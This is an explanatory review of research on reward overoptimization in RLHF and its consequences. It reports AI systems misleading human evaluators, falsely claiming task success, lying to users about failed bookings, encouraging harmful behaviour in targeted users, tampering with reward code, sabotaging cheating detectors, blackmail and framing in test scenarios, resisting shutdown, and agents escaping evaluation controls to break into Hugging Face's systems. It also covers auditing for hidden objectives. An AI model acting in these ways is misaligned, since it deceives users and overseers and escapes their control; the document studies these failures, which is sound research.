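If raters mark down every error they see, training makes those errors rarer, but it doesn't directly discourage the errors they miss. The errors that remain after training therefore tend to be ones people don't notice, even if training didn't reward deception.

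Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy gives 100 wrong answers. Fifty contain an obvious error, which raters catch 90% of the time, and fifty contain a subtle one, which they catch 20% of the time. Training could remove 40 of the obvious errors in either of two ways.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Wrong answers that raters accept | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45% |
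| Training corrects 40 answers | 10 | 50 | 41 | 68% |
| Training swaps 40 obvious errors for subtle ones | 10 | 90 | 73 | 73% |

The false positive rate rises a lot in both cases, but if training corrects the answers, the policy has improved and raters accept slightly fewer wrong answers than before. A rising rate is a bad sign only if the number of wrong answers hasn't fallen, so studies of this problem have to measure both correctness and approval.

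Whether people notice a failure also depends on whether they share the reward model's weakness. If a reward model overrates code fragments, people don't share that flaw, and they reject its highest-scoring text as soon as they read it. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rejected the overoptimized Reddit summaries in this way. But a reward model can also learn a weakness from people, such as overrating any claim that comes with a precise statistic. A policy that exploits this weakness will write text that people overrate for the same reason the reward model does.

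### When two readers disagree

A 2020 summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues offers an early hint that optimized text is harder to judge. Labellers compared two summaries from the same policy, and the researchers checked how often two labellers picked the same one. By chance, they would agree half the time. They agreed 70.8% of the time for a policy with 6.7 billion parameters that had only learned to imitate human summaries, but 60.4% of the time for a policy of the same size trained with human feedback.

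The second figure has a standard error of 5.9 points, so the difference between the two is about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. The reward models' agreement with labellers is stronger evidence. The larger model matched a labeller's choice 69.7% of the time on the imitating policy's summaries and 62.3% on the optimized policy's, a drop of about three standard errors. The smaller model's agreement fell from 67.5% to 57.4%.

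None of this shows that optimization fooled anyone, because the optimized summaries may simply differ less from each other. Training concentrates a policy's output, and two nearly equal summaries are hard to rank. If each labeller independently picks the better summary with probability p, two labellers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 70.8% implies that each labeller picks the favoured summary with probability 0.82, and a rate of 60.4% implies a probability of 0.73. In log-odds, the quality gap between the summaries shrinks from 1.53 to 0.98. If every pair had the same gap, making the summaries about a third closer in quality would account for the whole fall in agreement, even if labellers were as good at telling them apart as before. The optimized policy was also one of the lightly trained policies, whose summaries people liked.

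### A test with known answers

Experimenters can't tell whether people are being fooled unless they know which outputs are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers and distinguished three kinds of reward. The oracle reward is whether the output is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that person's judgement. Most experiments on overoptimization compare only the training reward with some measure of truth, so they can't show whether the exploits would also fool people.

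The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The researchers cut the options for each question to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy picked an option and argued for it. One version of the policy was trained with a task-specific reward model, built from people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other with a general reward model, built from Chatbot Arena preferences.

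The second task was programming, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the program on set inputs and check the results. In a pilot study, people judged programs by writing about 2.4 simple tests each, so the training reward checked only the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

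Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the answers to the questions and 20 to judge the programs, then dropped those who did badly or cheated in a training round. That left 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten programmers, all students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

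| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Human verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the policies had replaced obvious errors with subtle ones, as in the last row of the invented example. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time.

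The false positive rates come only from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each question had two options, so the policy must have picked the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument differed. This makes the comparison unusually well controlled, though the sampling method implies that each rate is based on only about 100 questions. Error rates rose for 71% to 76% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

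In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the training reward. The policies became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less, but the policies could still convince fewer people. On the reading questions, people often marked their answers "unsure" because the policies had not been trained to explain their answers well.

### How the wrong answers got through

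The Llama policy invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF the inventions were often irrelevant or made no sense. One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before RLHF, the policy defended the wrong answer with a vague argument about savings, and afterward it defended the same answer with made-up quotations about economic studies, including a claimed gain of $1.7 billion a year for the United Kingdom. The reader agreed with the trained policy, citing the statistics.

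Other arguments quoted real sentences from the passage that didn't support the conclusion, so a reader who checked the quotations would have found them. The trained policy also contradicted itself less. Before RLHF, the model might argue for option A for several sentences and then choose B, which gave readers an easy reason to reject the answer.

The trained DeepSeek policy's wrong programs passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote, while the original policy's wrong programs often failed the first one. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. In one case, the original policy's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear layout let the evaluator spot a missing condition. The trained policy's program passed only 33%, but the evaluator couldn't follow it, wrote three tests instead,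 and accepted it when it passed all three.

Many evaluators first looked for code that might crash on unusual inputs, and the trained policy wrote less of it. This improved the code, but it also removed the clue they relied on to find worse mistakes.

The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained policy's programs, spending longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

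### Too little time, and the wrong incentives?

In three minutes, a person reading 240 words a minute would get through about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage, which is roughly 3,750 words. Someone with an hour would surely catch more of the invented quotations. The time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't explain the rise by itself, but it may have made the rise larger. Wen and colleagues note that they didn't test evaluators of different abilities. Their results describe people who check answers quickly, as many chatbot users do.

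Pay may have distorted the confidence ratings. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence, $4 for one given with 75%, $2 for "unsure" or a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong verdict at 100%. If p is the chance that a verdict is right, claiming certainty pays

9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 8p

dollars on average. Even at p = 0.5 this comes to $5, compared with $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for admitting doubt. The scheme rewards bluffing in people much as benchmarks reward it in models. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" and warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities. But approving and rejecting paid the same, so the scheme gave nobody a reason to accept wrong programs.

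### The missing story

The most serious published criticism of the study concerns its training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on it and ended up auditing its code. They report the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the ICLR 2026 blog-post track.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward arguments that sounded right but couldn't check them against the story. The policy received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut the text at about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, about 98% of the policy's answers were the same letter, so in effect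 the policy learned to argue for an answer it had chosen without using the story.

They then ran a repaired version with the general reward. Both models saw the whole story, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the policy reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so RLHF now made the policy more truthful.

It isn't clear which change mattered most. When Chandna and colleagues hid the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop the fall, so the original effect was fragile and missing information wasn't its only cause. This conflicts with their statement that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text.

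Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and they note that popular training software also cuts long texts short. They now describe the work as a model organism, a system researchers build to study a problem, and maintain that nobody trained it to deceive. A reader of the critique objected that the 2024 paper had claimed to study "standard, innocuous practices" and that later papers cite it as a natural example. The objection is fair, because the paper's text never discusses the omission, although a table in the appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage.

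The critique affects how to interpret the study more than it affects the measurements. It leaves little reason to think that ordinary RLHF on reading questions produces persuasive falsehoods at the reported rate. But the human readers had the story and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers once the arguments were good. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study. They think the reported effects are probably much too large but still find the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models.

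The programming result also holds up better than the reading result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward checked only two easy tests by design, and a developer with too few tests could make the same mistake today.

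A later result supports the critics' point about context. *ContextRL* (2026) gave reward models responses that had wrongly passed as correct. The models caught more of the errors as they received more reference material, and the gap between a 32-billion-parameter model and a 235-billion-parameter one narrowed. An evaluator that seems too weak for a task may therefore just need more reference material.

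### Newer models and busy readers

No published study seems to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human experiment with a frontier model. More recent evidence covers only parts of the problem.

Agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, can report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with automatic checks of their work. False-success rates were about 30% to 35% for two Anthropic models, 40% to 50% for Gemini and GLM-5, and highest for Alibaba's Qwen models. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the overall rate was 75.8%. A program can detect these failures easily, but a person who delegated the task to save time would have to check the work. The rates don't show how often users believe the false reports, or whether optimization against an evaluator caused them.

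Inattention can be as much of a problem as subtle errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers to judge summaries of long inputs. They screened participants, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing a simple, visible attention check, but only 24% passed. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, both passed the same check. The models were better at catching conspicuous errors than subtle ones, so using them as judges instead would not remove the selection effect.

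*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used AI to look for failures in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Carefully reviewing a single transcript can take a person extensive research and, according to the paper, is often feasible only with AI assistance. With the best method, the two AI annotators, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, disagreed on only 6% of cases. But two similar models may miss the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate. The method also relies on annotators that are much more capable than the chatbots in the transcripts, and no such annotators exist for the newest models.

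### Searching for a habit on purpose

Some failures can't be recognized from a single answer. One mention of a goblin looks like a joke, and OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins only after it had spread through several models. OpenAI also missed GPT-4o's flattery before launch because none of its launch tests measured it. An auditor can instead examine a whole model, along with its training data and internal activity, to investigate what it has learned to do.

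Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic. They built a model with the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. First they trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher ratings when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to avoid revealing that it did so. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about, so it had learned the general aim.

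Four teams who knew nothing about this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights (the numbers that define the network) and its training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts on the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. For example, one feature might be active whenever the text concerns reward models, and an auditor who found it would know where to look next.

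Detectors that use a model's internal activity can miss these failures. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of detector that had scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. On their own policy's wrong programs, it did little better than guessing. The detector is meant to detect signs that a model is knowingly misbehaving, which may be absent in a policy that has merely learned which programs pass simple tests.

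The auditing result may also be too encouraging. Anthropic's training data contained documents that spelled out the biases, so a text search could find them. An ordinary reward model's biases are spread across thousands of comparisons, and no document lists them. But the researchers had also trained their model to hide its aim, which ordinary RLHF doesn't do on purpose. Four teams and one model are too few to tell whether an ordinary model would be easier or harder to audit.

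The difference in the teams' access is probably the most useful part of the comparison, although the fourth team may have failed for other reasons too. Like that team, most users and many outside researchers can only send prompts and read the replies.

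## Do these behaviours lead to serious harm?

Most of the failures described so far waste a reader's time or leave them with a wrong answer. Training against an imperfect evaluator could cause more serious harm in two ways. If people approve of something harmful, such as encouragement to take drugs, training rewards it directly. A policy might also learn a small exploit, such as quitting a programming test before it runs, and then behave worse in situations unrelated to programming.

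### When users reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's reward in April 2025. The users were simulated, most of them by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one setting. The main chatbot started as the same Llama model, which already had safety training. In each round it held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The rounds continued until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

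| Setting | What tends to earn approval | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful that the user wants to do | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user takes the step and enjoys it | To leave out the risks, so that more users take the step |
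| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned them too.

Not all real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were exploitable. These users' profiles implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

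The size of the exploitable minority matters little when the prompt includes the user's profile. Suppose encouragement earns one point from an exploitable user and loses one point with anyone else. If 2% of users are exploitable, a policy that couldn't tell users apart would lose 0.96 points on average by encouraging everybody, and training would discourage the habit. But with the profile in the prompt, the policy can treat the two groups differently. The formula for the best penalized policy determines the replies to each prompt separately, so the result doesn't depend on the share of exploitable users, although a smaller group does give the policy fewer examples to learn from.

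Profiles that hint at gullibility make targeting easy, though Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the profiles differed in other ways. Paid raters are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about them.

Ordinary tests can miss such a policy. If 2% of users are exploitable and the policy behaves badly only with them, at most 2% of its replies in a test on random users will be bad. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained policies often scored about the same as before training, and the policy trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference.

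The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the policy's benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the policy stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage users from travelling, which is harder for a filter or a user to detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

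These experiments test how bad ratings affect training, but they don't measure how many people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues chose the settings because they expected problems there, and they say the setup for advice on risky steps is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of exploitable users is plausible, which seems right. People do give higher ratings to replies that approve of their conduct in a quarrel, but nobody has shown that they reward encouragement of violence or drug use often enough to shape a real model.

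### Winning customers, votes and attention

A company could also train a model on what sells. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 people with different life stories. The model then learned to imitate the version the majority preferred.

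The table gives the results for El and Zou's second method, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model's text won 55% of comparisons with the original model's text. GPT-4o checked the messages for each kind of harm.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate, in percentage points | Share of messages with each harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|
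| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

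Nearly every harm increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful, but disinformation in Llama's social-media posts fell. In one pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. GPT-4o's check counts both as violations. A buyer might well rely on the silicone claim, but the changed death toll would mislead few people about anything important.

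The abstract makes these results sound more dramatic than they are. Its 188.6% rise in social-media disinformation is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in 1,024, and GPT-4o's count for the untrained model varied by more than that between repeated checks. Except for social media, the abstract also combines figures from different runs. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are Qwen's, from a run that gained only 2.4 points. For sales, the gain and the harm come from different training methods.

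Small increases can still matter when a model is used heavily. If the rise in Llama's misleading pitches is real, a company that sent a million pitches a day would send about 3,200 additional misleading ones a day.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't penalize a pitch for inventing a material. Real buyers might know the product or return it, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalize fabrication. In their one test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This showed that the sales gain was real, but not whether deception had caused it.

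El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by demographic facts, such as age and income, instead of life stories. The gains were as large or larger. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The link between winning and lying therefore depends on the audience, even when the same model simulates every member.

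The training also involved very little optimization. Choosing the better of two versions is best-of-n sampling with n = 2, for which the formula gives a KL divergence of log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19 nats. Fine-tuning may have moved the models further than that, but these results are still weak evidence of what prolonged optimization for sales would do.

### From small exploits to larger ones

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents the more alarming view that exploits escalate. A policy starts by exploiting surface features such as length and flattery, then fabricates reasoning, then manipulates its judge, and finally tampers with the tests or tools around it. This sequence is part of a hypothesis, and the evidence for the separate steps is uneven.

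*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, was the first well-known test of whether a model that learns minor exploits goes on to more serious ones. The researchers trained a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, which it had never seen in training. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never did this in 100,000 trials. The training therefore led to reward tampering, but only rarely, and it included much worse exploits than flattery.

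*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method, training models to imitate over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a crude evaluator on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a short program. The trained models also exploited evaluators in new tasks. GPT-4.1 gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including fantasies of ruling as a dictator, and tried to avoid being shut down. Other models showed less of this or none. Because the models learned by imitation, the study can't show what they would have learned from reward.

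Exploits also spread to similar tasks, which is less surprising. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that exploits learned on one programming task carried over to others, though less often to harder ones. The spread also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, training on some exploits made OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models more likely to use unfamiliar ones whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models became more likely to use them only when asked.

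### Anthropic's experiment

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that results from narrow training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it could arise from reward in realistic training. They first told a model about three ways to cheat at programming tasks, either through invented documents added to its training text or through hints in the prompt. The model could end the program with a success code before any test ran, replace the answer with an object that compares as equal to anything, or alter the test report. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models, choosing tasks on which these tricks worked.

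Once the model had learned to cheat, it behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. In one, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that could detect misbehaving AI, and it has material it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the project. In another, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. When simply asked about its goals, the model reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. In 12% of trials, it sabotaged code meant to help researchers detect cheating.

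The misconduct rose when the model learned to cheat, not when it read about cheating, which helps separate the effects of the two. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like tests but left much of the misconduct in tasks where it acted with tools, so a chat-based test would have missed it.

### What permission changes

When a sentence or two in the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated nearly all the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same idea in supervised fine-tuning. In four settings, training prompts that asked for the bad behaviour made models less likely to show it later, without much loss of useful skills.

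One explanation is that training also teaches a model what sort of assistant it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 99% weight on being a decent assistant and 1% on being a ruthless one. When the prompt forbids cheating, a decent assistant cheats 1% of the time and a ruthless one 50%. Seeing itself cheat, the model should raise the weight on "ruthless" to

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34

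When the prompt permits cheating, both kinds of assistant might cheat half the time, so the weight stays at 1%. A network doesn't have to carry out this calculation. The example only shows how what a network learns from an action can depend on the context.

### Attempts to repeat it

Outsiders couldn't check the result directly, because Anthropic's model and training tasks are private. Three groups tried something similar with open models in 2026:

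- Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published their results from the UK AI Security Institute in March.
- Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, followed in June.
- Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reported theirs in September.

All three got models to cheat. They disagree about what happened next.

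| Study | Models | How the models learned about the tricks | Wider misconduct | Effect of the prompt's attitude to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Documents or hints | Strong on many tests | Permission prevented most of it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo, 7 and 32 billion parameters; GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion | Documents, hints or both | Uneven, mostly on two tests | Unclear |
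| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5; GPT-OSS, 120 billion | By trial and error | Almost none | A strict ban made no difference |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Hints, with or without documents | A clear rise | Permission prevented it |

In the worst of Golechha and colleagues' runs with documents alone, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague 65% of the time, but its rates on three other tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. They report an average of 12.8%, which is the total of those four rates divided by six. They describe dropping two of the original six tests, so an average over the remaining four would be 19.3%. Both averages come mostly from the framing scenario. They also trained control models on the same tasks with the tricks disabled. The increase over the control was clearly significant for the larger Olmo model, but not for the run with the 65% rate, because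 its control had also drifted towards misconduct.

Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models a much wider range of tasks and told them nothing about how to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet GPT-OSS and Kimi both scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests of misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes failed the blackmail scenario, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition.

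Jose and Stastny came closest to reproducing the original finding. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and included hints in the prompt that described how to cheat. Across five runs, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct. Models trained on a repaired version of the tasks scored lower, as did models whose prompts permitted cheating.

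Jose and Stastny also tried to give models permission to cheat in advance, by training them on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The models then spoke well of cheating, even when an opponent argued against it. But after they learned to cheat, their misconduct scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. With five runs in one group and four in the other, a separation this complete would occur by chance 0.8% of the time (1 in 126).

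This counts against a simple version of the explanation above. If a model's view of cheating determined what it learned from cheating, documents that defended cheating should have helped. Yudelson and Ivanov's strict ban should also have made things worse, since cheating despite the ban should be stronger evidence of bad character. But their models never mentioned the ban and perhaps learned to ignore it. Golechha and colleagues saw the highest rates on two tests in runs with inoculation prompts, although they did only one run per prompt.

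The choice of model probably contributes to the large differences between the results. Golechha and colleagues got different results from different models on the same tasks. The large GPT-OSS model appears in two of the studies, and both found little or no rise in misconduct from rewarded cheating alone, although Yudelson and Ivanov could produce broad misconduct in it, and in Kimi, through supervised fine-tuning. The documents may matter as well, since they could teach a model to see separate tricks as one kind of bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny's model behaved worse with documents than without. A model might also generalise more broadly from a few tricks that always work than from many that work only sometimes. But none of the three studies reports a comparison that changed only the range of tricks, so the effect of that range is still unknown.

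Golechha and colleagues found that in some runs with a stronger KL penalty, the model described an honest attempt at the problem in its written reasoning and then cheated. Those runs also showed less misconduct, which could mean that the penalty limited the harm or that it made the harm harder to detect. The researchers had too few runs to tell which.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. An early Fortune article (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later examined the agents' behaviour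 over six days at OpenAI for the evaluation organization METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's summary of their report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and they seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

The agents aimed at the scorer instead of the task, which is a familiar pattern, and this time they damaged a third party. But the incident is weak evidence about chatbots trained on people's preferences. The agents had tools, a network to explore and a task that called for breaking into software, whereas a chatbot without tools can only write a reply. The incident also happened during an evaluation, and none of these accounts compares the model with one trained on better rewards, so they can't show whether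 earlier reward hacking caused it. The incident does show that an evaluator's flaws can lead to much more harm once a model can act.

### Could longer answers lead to worse?

There are good reasons not to be alarmed about ordinary chatbots yet. In most of the experiments on wider misconduct, researchers told the model how to cheat, and Jose and Stastny's faulty tests gave an honest solution little chance of passing. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found the tricks themselves, but they showed almost no wider misconduct. The studies of approval and sales relied on simulated people. The rates of harm were often low, and some of the highest came from a single fictional scenario that gave the model an obvious motive and an easy opportunity.

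Some of these objections are stronger than others. An experiment with planted exploits is a poor guide to how often a problem arises, but it can still show what happens once it does. Real training tasks also have flaws. The judges and unit tests described earlier gave full marks to wrong answers even though nobody had planted the errors. Even if these behaviours are unlikely in any one conversation, they can still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

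The evidence is weakest for the most common failures. None of these studies rewarded a model for length, bullet points or stock phrases and then tested whether it would blackmail someone. A decent assistant is about as likely as a ruthless one to write a long answer, so by the reasoning used for permission, learning to write long answers should have little effect on the model's character. However, Jose and Stastny cite a 2025 report by Woodruff in which emergent misalignment followed from training on aesthetic preferences, so training need not look harmful to cause broader misalignment. Preferences in art or music are still different from a habit of writing too much, so this finding may not apply to long answers.

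Flattery is a more plausible starting point, because it can require a model to say false things. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviours consistently carried over between variants of the same setting, and often to other settings. But their users had rewarded serious harm from the start. A more relevant experiment would train a policy on the mild approval that real users give, then run Anthropic's tests on it.

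## Does this behaviour show that human values are fragile?

Writers on AI risk have long worried that a very capable system strongly optimizing slightly wrong values would destroy nearly everything people care about. This thesis is called value fragility. An overoptimized chatbot looks like a small test of it, because training optimizes hard for a reward model that is a slightly wrong version of what people want, but the results can support opposite conclusions.

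### A future without boredom

The best-known statement of the thesis is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He claims the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would look for a very good experience and then replay it forever, because a pure maximizer explores only as long as exploring is likely to improve its results, and then repeats the best option it has found. People want some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as an accident of human evolution that most possible minds would not share.

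Yudkowsky gives two other examples. One is a mind that enjoys the feelings of discovery and friendship but never discovers anything or helps anyone. The other is a mind that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, though he is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, but not that this is true of every value. He states this conclusion in the essay without a full argument, which he says would include three quarters of his earlier blog posts.

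### A missing nose or a slightly wrong one

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that leaving out boredom deletes a whole component of human values. A face with no nose looks wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. If a system learns values from plenty of data, its errors will probably be small too, and Grace can't think of a small error that would be a disaster.

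Grace adds that people's values differ, perhaps even after long reflection, so "human values" refers to a range of values rather than a single set. A future run by an AI with values in that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by some other person. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share our values during training, since its real values could be almost anything.

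A small example shows how much depends on the kind of error. Suppose a future is worth √(ab), where a is comfort and b is novelty, so that it is worthless if either is missing. A mind has ten units of resources to divide between them. If it maximizes a^w · b^(1−w), it spends 10w units on comfort. The correct weight w is 0.5.

| Weight on comfort | Comfort | Novelty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
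| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4.90 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 0.6 reduces the value by 2%, as Grace would expect, and a weight of 1 reduces it to zero, as Yudkowsky would expect. They disagree mostly about which row would describe a trained system.

One weakness of the comparison with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximizer searches for whatever scores highest on its learned standard. When researchers searched for high-scoring text without requiring it to be English, a reward model that had learned to recognize good answers scored some gibberish above GPT-5's answers. Accuracy on ordinary examples therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring output will be good.

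AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes a similar reply about ethics. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care above all about preventing suffering. The two groups have much in common today, but if each could optimize the universe without limit, classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and negative utilitarians for nothingness.

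### Several claims under one name

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, separates claims that people often run together:

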